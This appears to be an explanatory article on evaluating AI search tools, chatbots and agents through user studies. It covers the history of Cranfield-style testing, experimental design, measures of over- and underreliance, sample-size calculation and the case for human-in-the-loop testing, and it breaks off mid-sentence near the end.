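# User studies as a way to evaluate AI search tools and AI agents

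## What it means to test an AI search tool or agent with people

A user study is an experiment in which people use a system while researchers measure their behaviour, judgements and results. Researchers have run such studies on search systems for decades, and now also run them on chatbots, on AI search (tools that answer a query in written text instead of only listing links) and on agents, which take a series of actions for the user, such as browsing or editing files. For example, a person with a sudden, severe headache might describe it to a chatbot, which names possible causes and gives advice. The person then has to decide whether to lie down, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

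An evaluator can measure the chatbot's answer here, the person's decision, or the person's belief about the answer, and these may not match. Someone may misread good advice and stay at home, or ignore bad advice and call an ambulance, and feel sure of the choice either way. Bean, Payne and colleagues recorded all three in a randomised trial on cases like this one, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The transcripts showed which conditions the chatbot had named. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, then rated their confidence in the choice and their trust in language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies. The chatbot's answer can be graded without participants, but measuring decisions and beliefs requires people to read it.

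### Four ways to evaluate

An automated benchmark is a set of tasks that an answer key, a program or another model scores without any users taking part. The evaluator keeps the tasks, wording and scoring rule the same for every system. In the headache case, every chatbot would receive the same message listing all the symptoms, so any difference in their scores would come from the chatbots or from chance. The benchmark cannot measure whether a real patient would think to mention that the headache came on suddenly.

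In a user study, the researcher sets the task, the instructions and usually the setting, and decides which system each participant uses. Participants can vary in what they type, how closely they read, whether they ask a follow-up question and when they give up. They also vary in ways the researcher would rather control, including their background, knowledge of the subject and perseverance (Balog and Zhai, 2025, *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*).

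A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a person talking to the system under test. The idea is older than language models, but earlier simulators mostly chose from a short list of actions, such as clicking on a result or skipping it, and could not hold an open conversation. Balog and Zhai set the ambitious goal of an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user might take on a specific task with a specific system. A language model can hold an open conversation while playing the same person in every run, apart from randomness in its wording. *Iterating Toward Better Search* (2026) describes such a set-up for online shopping. One model plays a buyer who reacts only to what the shop's assistant returns, and the researchers swap the assistant while keeping the buyer the same. The test misses anything real shoppers do that the model would not.

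The remaining option is to study live use, in which people bring their own questions for their own reasons. A log study only records what they do. A field experiment, which companies usually call an A/B test, randomly assigns people different versions of a product during their ordinary use of it. The evaluator controls which version they get and very little else. Kelly (2009), in *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users*, describes one study in which researchers gave two working versions of a desktop search tool to 234 people in an organisation and gathered data on its use for six weeks.

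That freedom limits what researchers can measure. Outside the laboratory, they have no answer key for users' private questions, so field experiments rely on what the product can log. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that predicts the results of such experiments. The evaluator, frozen before the tests ran, forecast 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 81.1%, and it never got the direction of an effect wrong. But it predicted only engagement, meaning how people used the assistant within a session, which can be high even when the assistant misinforms them.

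### Links, answers and actions

A search engine that returns a list of links leaves the person to pick a page, read it and draw a conclusion. The evaluator can judge each document separately and compute precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Clicks and saved pages give some idea of how the person uses the results, but Kelly warns that they are only surrogates for thinking that nobody can observe. For example, a user may save a document because it taught them something, but the researcher has to infer that reason.

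When a tool writes an answer with citations, it has already chosen and read the sources for the user. Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. The evaluator now has to check whether the claims in the answer are correct and whether each cited page supports its claim. Clicks also become harder to interpret, because a user who opens none of the sources may have found what they needed or may have believed a mistake.

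Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and "underreliance" to mean rejecting output that is right. To count either, the evaluator must know the correct answer and record what the person concluded. The study must also include some wrong answers, whether they occur naturally or the researcher plants them, because evaluators cannot detect overreliance if the tool is always right.

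Evaluating an agent means evaluating a change it makes in the world, such as a booking, an edited file or a sent message. This suits automated scoring rather well. According to the overview in *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), benchmarks such as WebArena and OSWorld check the final state of a website or computer against the objective of the task. A program can confirm that a flight to Lisbon on the 14th is in the system, but not whether the traveller meant the 14th, would have noticed a wrong date before paying, or knew how to cancel. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) similarly criticizes simulations in which shopping agents bargain with each other for reporting the agreed price or the profit margin but little about the exchange between assistant and customer.

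Agents also make experiments harder to run. A participant may type one sentence and then wait, which leaves little behaviour to record. Two participants who type the same sentence may face different situations because the agent takes different steps for each. To test a shopping agent without having participants spend real money, a researcher must build a mock shop, where mistakes cost participants nothing.

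### The vocabulary of experiments

According to Kelly, an experiment compares at least two things, and the researcher manipulates something, such as which system a participant uses. Watching ten people try one chatbot in a laboratory is therefore a usability test, not an experiment. It may reveal many faults in the chatbot, but it cannot show that people do better with the chatbot than without it.

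*Random assignment* means putting participants into groups by chance. If a random number generator assigns each participant in the headache study to chatbot A or chatbot B, the two groups should have about the same mix of medical knowledge, patience and typing speed.

A *control group* does the task without the thing under test. In the headache study, this group might make their decisions with whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Studies of search systems more often compare against a second system, called the baseline, because it makes little sense to measure how well people find documents without a search system. Kelly points out that a baseline is easy to choose badly. If a researcher tests a new way of displaying results on a closed archive of newspaper articles and uses a commercial web search engine as the baseline, the two systems differ in so many ways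 that nobody could attribute the result to the display.

In a *between-subjects design*, each participant uses only one version of the system. For example, half the participants ask chatbot A about the headache and the other half ask chatbot B. In a *within-subjects design*, each participant uses every version, so one person asks A about the headache and then B about a chest pain. Researchers can then compare the same person's results with both chatbots and ask which one they prefer. But participants also learn from the first task and tire by the second, so the order has to vary, with some people starting with B.

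A study has *internal validity* if the difference the researcher found was caused by what the researcher varied. A comparison of two chatbots lacks it if the users of one happened to get easier cases. *Ecological validity* is how closely a study's setting and tasks resemble the real use the researcher wants to learn about. A paid volunteer who reads about a headache on a screen feels no pain or fear, and may decide differently from someone who feels both. Kelly discusses the broader idea of *external validity*, which is how far results generalise to the real world, and treats internal validity as necessary but not sufficient for it. Even a well-run study's results may hold only in the laboratory.

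### How users left the laboratory and came back

The practice of testing search systems without users goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of a college of aeronautics at Cranfield in England. *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* (Cleverdon, 1991), his own account, begins with a dispute among librarians over how to index the rapidly growing number of technical reports after the Second World War. In the first Cranfield test, his team indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers under four rival systems and tested each system with 1,200 questions. Each question was based on one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. All four systems succeeded about 74 to 82% of the time. Cleverdon traced most of the failures to human error in indexing, searching or clerical work, and only one in twenty to the indexing system.

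For the second test he wanted a laboratory "freed as far as possible from the contamination of operational variables". He wrote to some 200 researchers about a recent paper of theirs, asking them to state the problem behind it as a question and to grade the relevance of each reference they had cited on a scale of 1 to 5. Those references became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, and the researcher who wrote each question made the final decision on what was relevant. With the questions and judgements fixed, clerks could work out from prepared sheets what any of 29 indexing schemes would retrieve, so no one had to carry out the searches.

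Everybody, including Cleverdon, was surprised that single words taken straight from the documents did better than most of the elaborate schemes. Critics suspected the relevance judgements, so Cleverdon (1970), in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, obtained three new sets of them and ranked nineteen of the schemes again. Every new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.921 with the old one. This is good evidence that the order of the schemes did not depend on who judged relevance, but it does not show whether an engineer would have made more progress on a problem by using the winning scheme.

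The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, still uses the Cranfield method. Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, defends the method as cheaper and statistically more powerful than evaluation with users. In *TREC*, her 2007 article on the conference, she explains that the method abstracts away from particular tasks and users, and that success on the abstract task is necessary but not sufficient for helping people find things. Lecture slides from NIST list the usual objections, including that a document on the right topic may still be useless and that fixed judgements cannot account for a reader's needs changing during a search. The slides respond that the method is meant only to compare systems with each other. Balog and Zhai, and Breuer, Kreutz and colleagues (2024) in *Report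 on the Workshop on Simulations for Information Access*, view a Cranfield-style test as already simulating a user, though a very simple one who is not explicitly described.

Researchers in interactive information retrieval, the study of people searching with systems, brought real users back. Kelly describes the change as a move from asking whether a system retrieves relevant documents to asking "can people use this system to retrieve relevant documents?" For nine years from 1994, an Interactive Track at TREC tried to make such studies comparable, as the Cranfield method had done for tests of systems. It ran into problems that people testing chatbots today will recognise. Participants disagreed with the official assessors about what was relevant, so their scores partly measured agreement with the assessors. Standard measures assumed a list of 1,000 retrieved documents, far more than people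 would read. When nine research groups finally completed a shared experiment, each participant needed about three hours for six topics, and the results depended on the person and the topic as well as on the system. The track produced a standard protocol but no general design for comparing results between laboratories. Kelly's survey brought these scattered methods together because newcomers had little written guidance.

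### Where researchers disagree

The oldest dispute is whether a system's score predicts how well its users will do. Sanderson (2010) gave this question a section in his survey of test collections. For chatbots, researchers compare two scores. The model-alone score is how often a model gets a task right when it is given the whole task directly, and the user-with-model score is how often people get the same task right when they use that model for help. Few laboratories would pay for participants if the model-alone score reliably predicted the user-with-model score.

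Simulating users might avoid the expense of testing with people. At a workshop reported by Breuer and colleagues, Martin Mladenov of Google said that well-calibrated simulated users showed promise of replacing some A/B tests. A sceptic on the panel drew a comparison with aeroplanes, where engineers simulate turbulence with great care but passengers still get hurt because they have not fastened their belts. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and its findings are evidence against using simulation as the only test of an agent.

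There is even less agreement about how useful people's stated trust is as a measure. In the medical trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, though their own choices of care were no more accurate. Such ratings may reflect how pleasant the conversation was.

Kelly reports the general view that laboratory studies are more reliable but less valid than naturalistic ones, so it is unclear how far a given laboratory finding applies to everyday search. More fundamentally, user-study methods may not suit agents, because most were developed to study a person who types, reads and decides at every step, and an agent does much of its work while the person isn't watching.

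## How a controlled study is designed, measured and analysed

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 90 people imagined running an urban delivery service that needed vehicles. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants researched the cars with a search engine that returned links, while the others used a tool that wrote answers using GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI.

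People with the written answers took about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with links. The two groups chose about equally well on the four easy tasks. On the fifth, where the model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, 47% of the people with written answers chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with links. How far these results can be trusted depends on choices the researchers made, mostly before anyone took part.

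### The question and the preregistration

Spatharioti and colleagues asked how the two tools would differ in speed, decision accuracy and users' opinions, and how people would cope with the model's mistakes. Keeping these questions separate helped, because a single overall score would have hidden that the written answers were faster throughout but much worse on one task.

Many researchers also preregister a study. Before collecting data, they file a dated document that sets out their hypotheses, main measures, sample size, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis. They do this because a computer can log dozens of quantities about each participant. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated measures and the tools do not really differ on any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers can discount such a result only if they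 know which comparisons the researcher planned.

Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves. The researchers had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower the bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers later found hints of the predicted effect among people who rarely or never consume content about AI, but readers can see from the preregistration that this analysis was not planned in advance.

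A study can be partly preregistered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses about whether the assistant persuaded people, and labelled changes in confidence as a secondary measure outside the plan. Spatharioti and colleagues report no preregistration. This hardly matters for a 46-point gap on a task they designed to produce one, but it matters more for a small result such as the number of queries (p = 0.02).

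### What to compare the tool with

Comparing people who have an AI tool with a group who don't shows whether the tool changes anything. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants received six questions, with or without the option of consulting a model. Everyone could decline to answer, so the researchers could test whether access to the model made people less willing to decline. Some researchers also report how the model scores on its own.

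Spatharioti and colleagues used ordinary search with Bing results as the baseline and kept other conditions as equal as they could. Neither group knew what technology was behind its tool, and both had a short tutorial and could make up to ten searches per task. The researchers also prevented participants from having a conversation with the GPT-3.5 tool, since they could not have one with the search engine.

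The tools still differed in several ways. The GPT-3.5 tool did the arithmetic as well as reporting the measurements, and it showed no sources. It also relied on what the model had learned in training, because in spring 2023 the researchers had no public API for a model that searched the web. Many tools now fetch and cite pages that users can check, so the 47% is a poor guide to how often people go wrong with current tools.

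To test a single feature, researchers compare a tool with a copy that lacks it. *MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) tested a search assistant that prompts users to reflect, for example by suggesting that they open the cited sources. The comparison group had the same chat box and notepad without the prompts. Any difference between the groups should come from the prompts or chance, but this design does not test whether people would have done better with a search engine.

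### Tasks with a right answer

The car task has one correct choice because the instructions define cargo space as the maximum volume behind the driver's seat with the other seats folded down, length as the exterior length, and the better car as the one with the higher ratio of cargo space to length. Real buyers also care about price, comfort and reliability, and often do not begin with two candidates. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of product and a simplified decision. They expect people to be less careful about numbers when a rough value is enough, such as the calories in a food.

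Questions must be hard enough that participants need help. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 factual questions, each with two possible answers, based on children's books of strange facts. They asked 50 people to answer from memory and kept 12 questions that fewer than half got right. They note that using only difficult questions may limit how far their results generalise.

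Questions can also go out of date. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to reuse questions that had defeated two search chatbots in a public comparison. Newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. One was which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment, but updated sources later put Guyana first. The researchers had monitored the answers throughout data collection, so the change did not affect their results.

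### Planting errors

Spatharioti and colleagues found a mistake that GPT-3.5 made on its own. When asked about the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. They ran a range of likely queries automatically to confirm that this task was harder for the model than the others.

An error the model makes on its own is realistic, but the researcher cannot decide who sees it. On the final task, 27 of the 51 people with written answers received a wrong answer from the model, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received correct answers and chose correctly. Thirty of the 51 sent only one query. The model misled 23 of these, most of whom had pasted in the question unchanged, while the seven who got a correct answer had tended to reword it. The 47% success rate therefore mostly reflects how often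 people's wording led the model to make the error.

Prepared answers give the researcher more control. Yazan and colleagues showed each participant three correct and three incorrect chatbot answers, and randomly chose which questions got the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was right, even when it was wrong, so that correct and incorrect answers would look alike. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* compromises by using a model's genuine replies, recorded in one study and shown to participants in the next.

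Planted errors should resemble mistakes that real systems make. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), the researchers altered four statements from a data-analysis chatbot so that the chatbot misread a correct result or left out a filtering step, both common faults in such tools. A study can also include a question the system has no basis for answering. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kaate and colleagues in which an AI-generated customer made up a reply to such a question, and the researchers measured whether participants adopted it.

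The number of errors also affects how participants respond. Anthis and colleagues found that average bids fell from 27 cents when participants saw one error in ten to 24 cents with three and 21 cents with five. A study in which half the answers are wrong may therefore make people warier than a product that rarely fails would, and so underestimate how readily they would accept that product's occasional mistakes. In the debriefing, researchers should also tell participants which answers were false.

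### How many people to recruit, and whom

The sample size depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. By convention, the test has a significance level of 5%, meaning that it would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The study should also have a power of 80%, meaning that it would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. If the success rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

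n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For 93% against 47%, the bracketed term is 0.314 and the squared difference is 0.212, so n is about 12. The formula is only approximate for groups this small, so a careful researcher would recruit more. For 44% against 49%, the bracketed term is 0.496 but the squared difference is only 0.0025, so n rises to about 1,560. With 90 participants, Spatharioti and colleagues were very likely to detect the gap on the hard task but could easily have missed a gap of a few points on the easy ones.

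Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, which had an average of 309 participants. A study that splits that many people into two groups and asks each person one question can reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. Studies with several answers per person need a more complex calculation. Kim and colleagues chose a minimum of 300 people by repeatedly simulating their experiment with pilot data.

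Most of these participants come from websites where people take surveys and do small jobs for money. Spatharioti and colleagues recruited from one such site, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and accepted only workers with at least 2,500 approved jobs and a 99% approval rate. They paid $4 for the first experiment and, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), gave no bonus for correct answers. They argue that bonuses might have tempted people to look for answers outside the experiment, and that random assignment should spread careless workers evenly. It should, but carelessness may do more harm in one group than in the other, because a careless person given links has to open a page and find a number, while one given a written answer can just copy it.

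Anthis and colleagues gave participants a financial reason to be careful. A successful diagram earned 50 cents, and participants bid for the use of a tool whose price the computer drew at random. They paid that price only if they had bid at least as much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. The researchers also blocked pasted text to make it harder to answer with automated tools, which is a growing worry now that AI can fill in online surveys.

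Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such participants are reasonable for a study of a shopping tool, but a study of a tool for radiologists needs radiologists as participants.

### Assignment and order

The car study used a between-subjects design, in which each person used only one tool, so nobody carried facts or habits from one tool to the other. The first four tasks used random pairs from eight popular models, and the fifth was the same hard task for everyone. Both groups saw the hard task last, so comparing them on it is fair. The drop in accuracy among people with written answers is harder to interpret, because they had just finished four tasks on which the tool was usually right. Some might have checked the 4Runner's measurements if the hard task had come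 first. The researchers deliberately put it last, where overreliance was more likely.

Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem with a mixed design. Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout (between subjects) and saw both correct and incorrect answers (within subjects). The questions came in random order, and no question was always answered incorrectly, so the researchers could separate the effect of an error from the effects of its question and its position.

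### Logs and questionnaires

Task accuracy is the share of final choices that match the answer key. The software can also record when each task starts and ends, what people type and what they open. Participants in the car study sent an average of 2.5 queries per task with links and 1.9 with written answers. The researchers scored each query's complexity from 1 to 5 by counting the cars, the measurements and any request for the ratio. "Jeep wrangler length" scores 2, while a full comparison of two cars scores 5. Average complexity was 1.8 with links and 3.4 with written answers, so people asked the GPT-3.5 tool for more in each query.

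A participant who finishes in half the time may have been efficient or careless, depending on whether the answer is right. Recording how participants check answers helps to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues logged how many cited sources people opened and how long they spent outside the tool. Yazan and colleagues built a browser extension that recorded the address of each page participants visited during the task and let them delete entries. Earlier researchers had only asked people whether they looked elsewhere.

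Participants' memory of what they saw is less reliable than a log. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants were wrong about whether the results page had shown them an AI summary. The researchers note that some may have read the summary without realising that AI wrote it.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the researcher combines the six ratings into one score. The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures how easy a system is to use. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements, five positive and five negative, on a five-point scale. The researcher reverses the ratings for the negative statements and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage.

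Trust questionnaires measure people's attitudes, such as whether they consider the system dependable. These attitudes may not match reliance, which is what people do with the system's output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

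Spatharioti and colleagues asked participants for two ratings from 1 to 5 instead of using NASA-TLX or SUS. Participants rated their overall experience 4.41 with written answers and 3.10 with links. Ratings of reliability were high and almost identical in the two groups (p = 0.91), even though the model had just misled about half of the people who used it.

### Measuring reliance

With a known right answer and some planted errors, the simplest measures are

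overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

These formulas cannot separate people the tool misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have participants answer first, see the advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

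relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. The invented counts below describe 200 decisions between two options, with the tool right half the time.

| Tool's answer | User's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
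|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |

By the simple formulas, overreliance is (24 + 40) ÷ 100, or 64%, and underreliance is 12 ÷ 100, or 12%. Relative AI reliance is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%, and relative self-reliance is 36 ÷ 60, or 60%. People gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 24 of 60 cases, or 40%. The other 40 errors counted as overreliance came from people who already had the wrong answer.

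Raees and Papangelis use another formula for overreliance. They count the correct first answers that participants abandoned for wrong advice, and divide by all decisions with an initial disagreement, which gives 24 ÷ 100, or 24%. The same behaviour can count as 64%, 40% or 24% overreliance, so comparing percentages between papers means little until the reader has checked what each paper divides by.

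*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reports a switch fraction, which is how often people who disagree with the tool end up adopting its answer. For the invented users it is 52 ÷ 100, or 52%, but it counts the 28 good switches and the 24 bad ones alike. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people with the tool do better than either people alone or the tool alone. The invented users meet this standard, because their accuracy rises from 60% to 62% and the tool's is 50%. They still give up 24 right answers, so the standard is best read alongside the two separate ratios.

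It is now normal to ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, and then for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It suits yes-or-no advice better than a chatbot, since people rarely write down an answer before they search. A chatbot may also influence someone gradually over many turns, and a user may accept one claim in a reply and reject the next, according to Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. They suggest tracking how a person's draft changes from turn to turn, and combining planted errors with records of whether users check the answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that final answers alone cannot distinguish reasoned acceptance from blind compliance, and records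 of checking help with this problem too.

### Exclusions

Online studies include some people who click through without reading. Kim and colleagues set their exclusion rules in advance and removed 12 of 320 people for finishing in under five minutes, failing attention questions or writing something off topic, but paid all 320. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* kept people who misreported the summary in its main analyses, then repeated those analyses without them as a check on the results.

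An exclusion rule can remove the behaviour a study is meant to measure. Yazan and colleagues reduced their sample from 231 participants to 199. One of their rules excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under 300 seconds. They took this as a sign of low effort, but complete overreliance would look the same, so the rule may have made overreliance seem rarer than it was.

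Unexplained losses of participants are worse, particularly if one group loses more people than the other. Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 90 people and describe no exclusions, yet their published statistics fit 24 correct choices out of 51 with written answers and 27 out of 29 with links, a total of only 80 people. People may have given up more often on the slower tool. Even if all ten missing people had used links and chosen the wrong car, 69% of that group (27 of 39) would have chosen correctly, still well above the 47% with written answers.

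### Analysis

Four answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of four people, because someone who misunderstands a ratio in one task will probably misunderstand it in the others. Suppose 100 people do four tasks each, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3. For comparing two groups of people, those 400 answers carry about as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 210, independent answers. An ordinary test that assumes all 400 are independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

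A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each person their own starting level. For the easy car tasks, it can be written as

log-odds of a correct choice = task level + b × tool + u

Here the tool variable is 0 for links and 1 for written answers, and b is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The term u is positive for people who tend to do well and negative for people who tend to do badly. The model estimates how much u varies across people and accounts for this variation when calculating the uncertainty of b.

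With this model, Spatharioti and colleagues estimated accuracy on the easy tasks at 92% with links (95% confidence interval 83% to 97%) and 95% with written answers (89% to 98%). The difference was not significant, but the intervals are wide enough that either tool could be meaningfully more accurate. For time, they used a similar model on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people. The tool's coefficient was −0.316, and 10 to the power of −0.316 is 0.48, so people with written answers took about half as long as people with links.

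Each participant gave one answer in the hard task, so an ordinary logistic regression was enough. The intervals, 76% to 98% with links and 34% to 61% with written answers, do not overlap. But the result comes from one question about one car, and more participants would not remove this limitation. Kim and colleagues, like Yazan and colleagues, used several questions and gave each a random term, which treats the questions as a sample of those they might have asked.

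### Testing a remedy

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would reduce overreliance. All 120 participants used the same written-answer tool for three tasks, the last of which was hard. One group saw plain text, a second saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green. The researchers had to use an older model, GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 did not provide these probabilities.

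On the hard task, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. Judging by the logs, highlighting may have helped by prompting more people to send follow-up queries. In the plain-text group, 19 people opened the last two tasks by asking for the full comparison. Only two of them sent a meaningful follow-up query, and all 19 got the last task wrong. With highlighting, 15 of the 31 people who opened the last task in the same way sent a meaningful follow-up query.

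To control the errors, the researchers secretly gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. Anyone who asked again was therefore likely to get the right numbers, whereas an ordinary tool might repeat its mistake. The experiment is good evidence that a warning makes people check, but it probably overstates how much checking with the same tool would help them. It also had too few participants to show which kind of highlighting works better, since distinguishing 58% from 53% would take about 1,550 people per group.

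## The case for testing with people

Many evaluations of AI already involve people, but mostly as judges. To assess whether its Gemini models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for example, Google had experts judge the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that such experts grade a model's output without trying to use it.

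Researchers who want more user studies make three arguments: users decide what to tell the system, they decide what to accept from it, and some effects, such as learning and dependence, occur only in users. Each argument could be wrong without affecting the others, and each calls for a different measurement.

### What users tell the system

A benchmark question normally contains everything the model needs, but a person with a headache may not know to mention that it started suddenly, which leaves the model with a less complete description.

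If such omissions are common, evaluators should test models on messages that users write. This would not always require new participants, since an evaluator could collect a thousand opening messages about headaches once and send them to every new model. But this method can only test the first reply, because what the user writes next depends on that reply. If the chatbot asks whether the pain came on suddenly, the user will probably supply the missing fact, which might otherwise never come up.

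An evaluator could refute this argument for a particular task by testing several models on both the complete descriptions and the users' own conversations. If each model did as well with the conversations as with the descriptions, the omissions would not matter. If they all did worse with the conversations by about the same amount, the benchmark would exaggerate how well they work in practice but still rank them correctly.

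### What users accept

Suppose a system answers a share s of questions correctly. Its users accept a share a of the correct answers, and when the system is wrong they still reach the right answer in a share r of cases. If everyone who rejects a correct answer ends up with a wrong one, then

users' accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × r

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Its users reach the right answer in 90% of the cases where the system is right (a = 0.9) and in half of the cases where it is wrong (r = 0.5), so they are right 82% of the time overall. A rival system is right 85% of the time, but it writes so persuasively that its users catch few of its mistakes, and r falls to 0.1. If a stays the same, the rival's users are right only 78% of the time, although the rival would score higher on a benchmark.

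This argument therefore depends on a and r differing between systems. If both were the same for every system and a were larger than r, the more accurate system would always have the more accurate users, and a benchmark would be enough to choose between systems. To find out whether a and r differ, researchers have to record what users conclude from both right and wrong outputs.

Users reject some of the useful items that a system gives them. NIST's *Proceedings* (2000) summarise a search experiment at the University of Sheffield in which participants rejected over half of the items they examined that official assessors considered relevant. Some of those items may have been useless to the participants, but if so, the assessors' judgements were a poor guide to what users needed.

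### What changes in the user

A student who uses a chatbot for algebra homework and hands in perfect answers may have learned algebra or only how to ask the chatbot. The chatbot's replies could be identical in both cases, so a researcher has to test the student later without the chatbot to tell the difference. Detecting misplaced confidence requires comparing how sure people are with how often they are right, and dependence may take weeks to appear.

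Ibrahim and colleagues apply this argument to what they call interaction harms, which emerge as people keep using a system. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), they set out principles for designing tests of these harms and describe the practical problems of running such tests on a large scale. They point to medicine and the car industry, which study how their products affect people both during development and after release. The comparison only partly supports their argument, since car makers also do a lot of testing with dummies.

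Learning by definition happens in the learner, but researchers might find a way to predict it without participants. If an automatic count of how often chatbots gave away the full solution reliably predicted students' later exam results, evaluators could use the count instead of testing students.

### What the supporters propose

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee et al., 2022) proposed an early framework, HALIE, for testing language models with people. It covers five tasks: social dialogue, question answering, crossword puzzles, summarising text and inventing metaphors. For each task, the researcher specifies what the user and the model can do and records the whole interaction. According to the survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), HALIE goes beyond grading a model's output in three ways. HALIE also evaluates the process, such as the user's edits, collects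 judgements from the people who used the model, and measures preferences such as enjoyment. Enjoyment is very different from learning or dependence, so HALIE supports the first two arguments better than the third.

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together and the evaluator scores the result. They argue that these evaluations would measure qualities such as helpfulness directly and turn developers' attention from replacing people to assisting them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) develops the second point. It grants that comparing AI with people working alone is a cheap way to gauge some capabilities, but argues that the practice steers developers towards replacing human labour and so risks increasing inequality. User studies cannot settle this claim about developers'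 incentives, which could be false even if all three arguments above were right.

Centaur evaluations are still at an early stage. A project page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own as "currently being prepared". *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for programming, selects tasks that an AI agent alone would rarely solve and that contain too much repetitive work for a person to do efficiently by hand. The designers chose tasks on which a person and an agent together should beat either alone, so a win would not show how often teams are better in ordinary programming. The tasks also stop qualifying once agents can do them alone.

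A team's score does not show how much the AI contributed, since the person might have done just as well without it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, with web search and other ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They want to know how much more harm someone could do with a model, which they call harmful capability uplift, and they define two ratios:

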